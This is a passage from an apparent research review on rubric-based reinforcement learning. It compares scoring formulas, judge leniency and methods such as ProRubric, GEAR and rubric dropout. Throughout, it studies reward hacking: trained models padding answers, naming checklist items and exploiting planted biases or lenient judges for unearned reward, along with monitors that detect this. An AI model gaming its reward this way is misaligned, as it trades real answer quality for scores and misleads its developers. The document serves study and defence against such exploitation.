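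They also trained a model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's. They conclude that the data do harm only when turned into an additive reward. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the criteria were used only to pick from six finished answers. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards higher scores for hundreds of steps, giving it far more opportunity to exploit gaps in the same criteria.

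### Groups with a failure clause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric, which first sorts the criteria into groups. A language model then rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group scores zero whatever else the answer contains.

One of the training rubrics has 32 criteria for answering a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognising the emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the expected tests, and communicating clearly. An answer fails the emergency group if, for example, it presents the situation as non-urgent.

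Each group has the combined weight of its criteria. If the model meets the criteria independently of one another, the effect on the expected reward of a small increase in $p_i$, the probability of meeting criterion $i$ in group $k$, is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_{\ell}W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the group's weight and $I_k$ is the set of criteria in it. The product is the probability that all the other criteria in the group hold.

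Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Improving one of the easy criteria adds reward at a rate of 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18 of the group's weight. Improving the hard one adds reward at a rate of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is more than four times as much. Under additive scoring, the rate would be 0.33 for each criterion.

The advantage disappears when several criteria are hard. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, improving one of the hard criteria adds 0.18, less than under additive scoring. Grouping favours finishing a nearly complete group, which may not be the one that matters most to the patient. The researchers found that models completed groups with one missing criterion more often than groups missing more. But this also happened under additive scoring, so the pattern does not confirm that the formula explains the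 improvement.

ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 36.8 and a coverage of 35.0. Its answer about the feverish baby was about half as long as the additive model's and met both criteria. Variants of the method show which parts mattered:

| Version of ProRubric | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
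| One group containing all criteria | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Failure clauses contributed 2.3 points, and possibly more, because the researchers removed only those that explicitly mentioned failure. Letting the judge award partial credit on a four-level scale made almost no difference, so the researchers acknowledge that strict conjunction does not explain the improvement. The successful versions all avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores.

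Putting everything into one group did equally well on appropriateness but less well on coverage. A single yes/no verdict gives GRPO little to learn from, and about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers received identical rewards.

Even the full method adds up the groups' scores. In the car accident rubric, the four groups have weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20, so an answer that fails the emergency group but passes the other three still scores 174 out of 233, or 0.75. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the reward for adding material across groups.

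They also added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. They gave it the average weight of a ProRubric group. Under additive scoring, this criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Under whole-checklist scoring, it raised appropriateness from 36.7 to 44.1. Together, the added criterion and whole-checklist scoring recovered 64% of the original loss.

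The added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so training with it is partly training for the test. Even so, the result shows that a change in content can have about as large an effect as a change in format, and that the two effects can add up. The general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added had less effect, perhaps because they carried less weight than the new criterion here, which makes up between a sixth and a third of the total.

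### The bicarbonate rubric in two groups

Under additive scoring, the short, safe answer to the bicarbonate question tied with the long, unsafe one, but grouping the criteria breaks the tie. For example, a "decision" group could contain the recommended dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning about overcorrection. Counting the fault's weight as positive, this group is worth 10 points. The other four criteria form a "working" group worth 13.

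| Group | Short, safe answer | Long, unsafe answer, strict judge | Long, unsafe answer, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Working (13) | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Score | 0.43 | 0 | 0.57 |

The short answer meets everything in the decision group and earns 10/23. The long answer recommends the wrong dose and fails that group. A strict judge also fails the long answer's working, because the criterion on calculation steps requires the answer to note the adjusted dose. With such a judge, grouping the criteria separates the two answers far better than adding up separate scores did.

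If the judge gives credit for the arithmetic alone, the unsafe answer completes the working group and wins with 13/23. Under additive scoring, the same mistake added only 3 points out of 22. Grouping makes the result depend more on a single verdict. A failure clause that voids the working group when the final dose is unsafe would return the score to zero, provided the judge applies it correctly.

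### Science, dialogue and writing

Additive scoring did the most harm in medicine. To compare fields, the researchers scored answers to 200 prompts from each field on the same four criteria. These required an answer to deal with the main request first, suit the user's situation, contain only useful material without repetition, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns of the table show how many points each method gained over additive scoring with the same criteria.

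| Field | Additive, change from untrained | ProRubric, change from untrained | Grouped, same wording: gain | Whole checklist: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +11.0 | – |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +7.6 | +5.5 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.5 | +7.6 |

The gains from grouping, and the gain in writing from scoring the checklist as a whole, come from single runs. The dialogue results fit the argument well, because changing only the scoring removed most of the loss. In science, neither method helped much. Rewriting the criteria one by one in ProRubric's style, while still adding up their scores, gained about two points, whereas ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, gained 7.5. The tilt in science therefore seems to depend on wording and grouping together.

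Merely naming checklist items cannot explain the loss in science. Adding an item's name left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers, because the criteria require specific derivations and results. However, adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 points. The trained model became much less likely to stick to useful material but slightly more likely to address the main request. Judges that compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed about whether the model had become worse overall.

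In writing, additive training improved appropriateness by 16 points, so adding up scores does not always cause a tilt. The edits did not predict this result, because unrequested material raised the reward by similar amounts in writing (18.9 points) and medicine (22.7 points), yet training had opposite effects in the two fields. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. The rubrics also differ, with about 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other fields, so the effect of the subject is hard to separate from the effect of the rubric.

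### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Grouping treats all criteria in a group alike, although some make sense only if others are met. For example, credit for using evidence well means little if the evidence is false. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes GEAR, a method that records these dependencies and reduces the credit for a criterion when something it depends on fails.

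A language model draws up a graph for each rubric before training. The score of criterion $i$ then becomes

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\left(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's original score, $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria it depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is zero if the criterion applies only when the other holds. The weighted sum then uses the adjusted scores.

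In the bicarbonate rubric, an annotator could make the correct dose a strong prerequisite for all four criteria about working. Under the lenient judge, the long answer would then keep a fifth of its 13 points, or 2.6. After the one-point penalty it would score 1.6/22, or 0.07, compared with 0.41 for the short answer.

But another annotator might decide that a sound dose requires applying the formula. The short answer, which does not show the formula, would then keep only one of its five points for the dose and score 0.23. The long answer would win with 0.55 under the lenient judge. Both graphs use the same sentences, so choosing between them requires a medical judgement that the rubric does not provide.

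Lv and colleagues trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters under several scoring methods. The table gives average scores on three rubric-based benchmarks in medicine, writing and law.

| Scoring method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Additive, with dependencies written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Strict gating (no credit if a prerequisite fails) | 64.0 | 64.1 |
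| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gating did worse than the plain sum, even though it used the same graph as GEAR. Lv and colleagues suggest that it withholds deserved credit when the judge is wrong about a prerequisite. Like the results for partial credit in ProRubric, this result is evidence against all-or-nothing rules as the remedy. Randomly rearranging the dependencies did not help either, so GEAR's advantage came from the particular relations in its graph.

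GEAR's average gain over additive scoring was 6.8 points. Writing the dependencies into the criteria, while still adding up the scores, gained 3.7 of those points. This makes the boundary between format and content less sharp, because a developer can express the same condition in the scoring formula or in the wording of a criterion.

Excluding ties, human annotators preferred the GEAR-trained model's answers to the additive model's in 72.9% of comparisons. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, and the benchmarks use rubrics too. The gains therefore show that training with GEAR produces answers that meet a rubric's aims better, but not whether it preserves qualities the rubric omits.

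Concern about compensation also arises with models that work with images. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images. Their reward drops to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Across three training sets, their models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models trained only on exact checks. But they changed several parts of the reward at once, so the comparison does not show how much this rule contributed. Such a strict rule may also suit their tasks better than medical advice, because a program checks many of the criteria and a judge has fewer to assess.

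### Equal weights with unequal effects

The arguments about compensation assume that criteria with equal weights have equal influence on the sum. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that this often fails because a judge separates success from failure more sharply on some criteria than on others. A criterion's gain, in their terms, is how much higher the judge scores answers that truly meet it than answers that do not, on average. Its real influence on the sum is its weight $w$ multiplied by this gain:

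$$\text{influence}=w\,\left(\bar s_{\text{met}}-\bar s_{\text{unmet}}\right)$$

where $\bar s_{\text{met}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{unmet}}$ are the two average scores.

For yes/no verdicts, the gain is the rate of correct passes minus the rate of false passes. Suppose a judge passes 95% of answers that give a helpline number and 5% of those that do not. For tact, it passes 70% of tactful answers and 40% of tactless ones. The gains are 0.9 and 0.3, so the helpline number counts three times as much as tact even though the developer gave them equal weights.

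Fan and colleagues tested an obvious correction, which is to rescale every criterion so that the gains are equal. They used the open model Mistral-7B as the judge and calculated the gains from known correct verdicts. Rescaling put fewer sets of answers in the right order in five of six comparisons. With the judge's raw scores on one dataset, the share in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Enlarging a small gain also enlarges the judge's errors on that criterion, so a criterion the judge can barely assess then adds a lot of noise.

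Their alternative limits extreme scores. For each group of answers, it estimates a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. No single criterion can then create a very large difference between two answers. Training Mistral-7B on writing prompts raised its WritingBench result from 43.3 to 52.2 with the limited scores, and to 45.8 with the unlimited ones.

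In the ranking tests, the correct order depends only on how many criteria each answer meets, so the tests measure how faithfully the sum follows the rubric. Unequal gains could contribute to the tilt if judges separate success from failure most sharply on criteria that an answer can meet just by mentioning something. Fan and colleagues attribute the differences in gain partly to how ambiguous the criteria are, which makes this plausible, but they did not test whether the criteria with the largest gains are the easiest to list and check.

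## The view that lenient judging causes the tilt

Fan and colleagues' gains are for a judge whose error rate does not depend on the answer. Other errors do depend on the answer, and a model in training can learn to write answers that cause them. On this view, the rubric and the scoring formula may both be sound, but the judge credits some criteria that an answer has not met, and the model learns which ones. In the bicarbonate example, a judge makes this kind of error if it accepts the arithmetic without the adjusted dose. The unsafe answer then scores higher, whether the formula adds the criteria up or groups them.

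### Random and exploitable errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and separates random errors from those a model can exploit. Random errors lower a criterion's gain, but they mostly just slow learning as long as the judge passes answers that meet the criterion more often than answers that do not.

Errors in judging can do far more damage when the model can exploit them. The survey describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which the survey also covers, a checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with that checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained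 with a correct checker.

Most of these studies use tasks with an answer key, so they apply to rubrics only by analogy. They still suggest that a judge's accuracy on sample answers poorly predicts what will happen in training, because the model may later write answers unlike the samples.

### Wrong credit under a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with rubrics. They trained the same model with either GPT-OSS-120B or the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the judge, in both medicine and science, and kept everything else the same. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three-model panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

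In science, GPT-4o-mini was clearly lenient. Wrong passes made up 19.8% of its verdicts and wrong fails 4.4%. In medicine the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. The untrained model's medical answers met fewer than a third of their criteria, so the judge passed roughly one unmet criterion in seven and failed roughly one met criterion in four. It was therefore not especially lenient toward medical answers before the model was trained.

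To follow the errors during training, the researchers had the model answer the same 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge passes it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,N_i\,F_i}{\sum_i w_i\,N_i}$$

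Here $N_i$ is 1 if the judge newly credits criterion $i$, and $F_i$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects the last two, the rate is 50%.

| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
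| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the criteria the model seemed to have newly met. That rate would also rise if real progress stopped while errors continued as before, and the panel's scores did level off. Some of the rate is probably noise, because a criterion whose verdict keeps flipping counts as new each time it is marked as met again.

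Other results make the rise hard to dismiss. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On HealthBench, which a different judge scored, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at that point.

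The panel can be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored just over 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits that the panel counted as wrong may be the panel's own mistakes. The weak judge was only four to six points behind on these fixed answers, although the training runs diverged widely.

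### Three kinds of mistake

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples in the table are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The judge passes "shows the calculation steps, then notes the adjusted dose" for the arithmetic alone |
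| Inferring content the answer does not state | 34.6% | It passes "explains why the first correction is only partial" because the answer recommends a low dose |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the claim | 29.4% | It passes "interprets the base deficit as severe and needing caution" because the answer mentions the base deficit |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the shares were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that language models generally have these weaknesses when they check rubrics. The similarity could partly come from the method, since one model explained every case and was instructed to name only the structural requirement that the judge had failed to enforce.

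Compound criteria are difficult to judge even with clear instructions. The judges' prompt told them to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, except where the criterion only listed examples. Yet 32.9% of all cases came from judges accepting one required element and overlooking another. Splitting such criteria would remove many of these mistakes, but the unearned reward might remain. If the bicarbonate criterion were split in two, the unsafe answer would legitimately earn the points for its arithmetic.

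### How much a better judge repairs

If lenient judging caused the whole tilt, a sufficiently accurate judge would eliminate it. In medicine, training with the weak judge lowered the answers' overall rating by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale when judges rated them without a rubric. With the strong judge, the rating fell by 0.95 points on the same measure and by 1.02 when the full panel rated the answers. In science, the drop was 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

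The strong judge therefore prevented 58% of the medical loss and 81% of the science loss, although each figure compares only two training runs. The weak judge also led to more padding, with medical answers growing to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the strong judge. Some of the harm from leniency may come from increasing the reward for additions.

The strong judge still made mistakes, but fixing them would probably not have removed the rest of the loss. When the panel applied the rubric to the medical answers, it too preferred the trained model on most prompts, so a training judge as accurate as the panel would probably have encouraged the same changes. Lenient judging is therefore a large but partial cause in these runs, and apparently a larger one in science than in medicine.

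### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Since wrong credit accumulates during training, a developer could limit the damage by stopping early. The training reward can't be used to detect the problem, because under the weak judge it kept rising almost to the last checkpoint. Checking every criterion with three frontier models does detect it, but is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. During training the model never sees the rubric. To measure the gap, the researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the model finds each word of those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. With $o$ for an answer, $x$ for the question and $C$ for the rubric, the gap is

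$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). The gap is normally negative, because the model wrote the answers with the rubric in view. As it approaches zero, the model is becoming more likely to write such answers unprompted.

The comparison works because models follow a rubric well when they can read it. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 out of 1 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Even after training with the weak judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

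Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's rubric score was at least 0.91, and the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, choosing a checkpoint by the gap gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while choosing by the training reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. Stopping at the right time therefore improved the panel score only slightly.

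The signal also can't detect a tilt that comes from the rubric itself, because it measures how close the model is to answers written to satisfy the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, while judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

### Planted biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting one. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer on the rubric, and the other checks only for a chosen feature that has nothing to do with quality. The reward is

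$$r=r_{\text{rubric}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the model begins to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases, on HealthBench and on instruction-following prompts from the VerInstruct dataset. The biases favoured particular words, a warm or polite tone, self-praise, and a rigid format. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare in the model's answers.

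The researchers defined the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They compared these starting points with the model's behaviour in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means that answers scoring over 0.5 on the rubric were more likely than the others to have the feature.

| Prompts and planted bias | Exploitation begins at step | Early odds ratio |
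|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

On each set of prompts, the model learned to exploit a bias sooner if good answers already tended to have the feature it rewarded. This makes sense, because rewarding good answers also makes their incidental features more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. The evidence is only six runs of one small model, but the order was the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

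Once discovered, a shortcut seemed to spread faster if the model could produce it easily. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the particular words every time but the required format only 66% of the time. The format was also the slowest to spread, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

Exploitation reduced the benefit of training and sometimes reversed it. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It reached only 43.2 with the tone bias and fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares whole answers, some of the affected models lost little or nothing. The researchers suspect that this judge rewards some of the same features.

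They also built an AI agent that reads training logs without access to the planted bonus. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of when the exploitation started was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at one training step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

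### Hiding part of the rubric

A model gains most from a shortcut if the same criterion rewards it at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore leave a random set of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, and choose a new set at every step. At least three criteria always remain, and they are the same for all sixteen answers to a prompt, so the answers' scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra judging, because the judge already returns verdicts on every criterion in one reply.

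Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average. The answer's total advantage over the group is $u=\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the average and variance of the advantage become

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer is six points ahead of its group because of a single criterion, and another is six points ahead because of six criteria worth a point each. If half the criteria are hidden at random, both have an average advantage of three points, but the variance is 9 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so an advantage that depends on a single shortcut becomes a much less reliable signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

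They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model on two outside benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, using the benchmarks' own rubrics. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

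The table gives the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Field and model size | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

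Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the later decline without preventing it. The largest science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using the full rubric, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover a good answer.

The medical gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria hidden, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The table reports the 26.2 run, but the 23.1 run is no better than training on the full rubric. The 3.1-point difference between the runs is larger than every medical gain in the table. The largest science model's gains of six to seven points are harder to attribute to chance.

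Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of field and size, but the largest gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs.

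Dropout changes only which verdicts count and keeps the same judge and criteria, yet it reduced wrong credit at the end of training. In science, with 8-billion-parameter models, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and the stronger judge rejected averaged 37.3% with the full rubric and 29.5% with half of it hidden. How much a judge's errors matter therefore depends partly on the format of the reward.

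### Whether the errors favour recognisable content

Judging errors would contribute to the tilt critics describe if judges were most generous towards content that is easy to recognise. A judge that matches topics instead of claims gives as much credit for mentioning a risk as for explaining it, and mentioning it takes less skill and space. In the edited medical answers from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a bare mention of a checklist item raised the additive reward by 7.3 points.

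The answers from late in Yang and colleagues' training runs fit this account. Without dropout, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. At the end of the comparison, GPT-4o-mini judged that the largest model met about 88% of the medical criteria, but the stronger judge accepted only 49%. GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all lenient, since the criteria it rejected and the stronger judge accepted made up no more than 3.1% of the total.

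Hiding half the rubric helped most where an answer had to be specific to the question. As graded by the stronger judge, the pass rate on criteria about the patient's context rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the rate for communication hardly changed (35.4% to 35.9%). In science, criteria that required a comparison gained 14 points, and those that required an example gained about 4. Yang and colleagues conclude that performance on demanding, content-heavy criteria deteriorates first when a model exploits its judge. The pattern is less regular in smaller models. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse on context with 30% of the rubric hidden than with none hidden.

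The planted biases suggest a slightly different account. Training spread features that good answers already tended to have and that the model could easily produce. Many easily recognised features meet both conditions, such as a polite closing line or advice to see a doctor. But a rigid format is easy to recognise too, and the model exploited it slowly in one setting and never in the other, so a feature that a judge can easily spot is not always one that the model can easily write.

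Some exploitable errors are unrelated to the qualities a rubric lists. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted answers merely because they opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". That judge compared answers with a reference instead of applying a rubric, but the case shows that lenient judging can also reward text with no useful content.

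A direct test would compare how often judges wrongly pass criteria that ask for a mention, an explanation or the absence of a false claim. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted wrong credits by the judge's mistake, and Yang and colleagues broke down the stronger judge's pass rates by type of criterion, but neither reported the rate of wrong credit for each type. The rate for criteria that forbid false claims is especially important, because if the judge overlooks false claims, a model can add facts without losing reward for the false ones.

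## Whether holistic judgement is a fair measure of what is lost

The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse also comes from language-model judges. Some are rubric-free, meaning they never see the training rubric, but they still follow written instructions about what makes an answer good. Others apply a second rubric. The size of the measured effect, and in some fields its direction, depends on which standard the researchers choose.

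### The instructions for rubric-free judges

Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without access to the rubric prefer the untrained medical model, and they publish the instructions used for this comparison. The judge rates five qualities from 1 to 7, then gives an overall score, which can differ from the average of those ratings. For factual correctness, an answer without detectable errors earns 7. One or two false claims lower the score to 5, three or four to 3, and five or more to 1. The judge must also rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

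This is a sensible standard for medicine, where any false claim can do harm, but it counts errors instead of measuring their rate. A hypothetical answer with one false claim among 20 would score 5, and one with three among 60 would score 3, although both are 95% correct. The trained model's error rate had hardly changed, so its lower rating for factual correctness may largely reflect the length of its answers.

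Padding also counts twice, because the written scales for conciseness and relevance both mention it. After training, the five ratings fell by 0.79 points on average, or by 0.26 without conciseness. Leaving out conciseness matters more on HealthBench, where the model's answers grew less. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, while conciseness fell by 1.38, factual correctness by 0.42 and relevance by 0.27. The average of all five ratings fell by 0.24, but without conciseness it rose by about 0.05. The judges did not compute their overall scores this way, but these averages show how much the HealthBench result depends on the value a reader places on brevity.

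The loss on the RubricHub prompts is harder to dismiss. It shrinks but remains when conciseness is left out, and each of the three judge models preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the judges every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first or second position can't explain the loss.

### Appropriateness as a second rubric

Appropriateness, the main measure of loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is a weighted sum of separate verdicts, so the case against additive scoring relies on an additive score. Meeting some criteria is less able to offset failing others here, because each conversation has only about two positive criteria. But the measure is still a rubric, so it would give a model no credit for improving in ways the physicians had not listed.

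Three judges applied the physicians' criteria to the answers of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and the additively trained one:

| Judge | Untrained | Additively trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | −19.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | −8.2 |

All three judges found a decline, so its direction is fairly certain, but its size varies more than threefold between them. Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the judge used in training and may share its errors. The share of the physicians' positive criteria that Doubao-lite passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% for the untrained model to between 44% and 46% for the trained one. This could be because the model learned to exploit the leniency of the Doubao family, or because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too strict with long answers.

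Physicians' labels offer a partial check on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Overall, it agrees with them almost as well as the average physician does, but less well on the benchmark's criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). GPT-4.1 was available and matches physicians more closely, scoring 0.71 over all the criteria against 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Outside medicine, "appropriateness" is the average of four general criteria, including one called redundancy, which counts against unhelpful or repeated material. A fall in appropriateness in science therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a fall in medicine.

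General criteria can also be poor at detecting serious faults. The researchers had added one to some training rubrics, covering directness, scope and fit to the user. To test it, they edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how often the training judge considered it unmet.

| Version of the answer | Criterion judged unmet |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Paraphrased | 56.3% |
| Key advice deleted | 57.1% |
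| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
| Rubric terms added | 81.7% |

Deleting the most important advice made barely more difference than rewording the answer, whereas adding rubric terms made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then rechecked a sample of the failures and judged 52.0% of those for the original answers to be unwarranted. These results come from only one judge applying one criterion, and a stronger judge might detect the missing advice. Still, a broad question about the whole answer can itself be biased, in this case against added material.

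### Opposite verdicts from two judges

The same researchers also had two judges compare whole answers without the training rubric. They told the judges to consider, in order, whether an answer deals with what the user asked, suits that user, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length. Each judge compared 100 pairs per field from each of three training runs, seeing every pair in both orders. A pair counts as undecided if the judge called a tie or changed its verdict when the order changed.

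| Field and judge | Prefers untrained | Undecided | Prefers trained | Untrained model's share of decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 93 | 71 | 65.7% |
| Medicine, GPT-5.6-luna | 229 | 55 | 16 | 93.6% |
| Science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 | 1.2% |
| Science, GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 | 90.3% |
| Dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 | 117 | 138 | 24.3% |
| Dialogue, GPT-5.6-luna | 81 | 114 | 99 | 44.9% |
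| Writing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 8 | 292 | 0.0% |
| Writing, GPT-5.6-luna | 4 | 30 | 266 | 1.4% |

In science, the judges came to nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna hardly ever did. GPT-5.6-luna was less certain than the percentages suggest, though, because it preferred the untrained model in only half of the 300 pairs and left 134 undecided.

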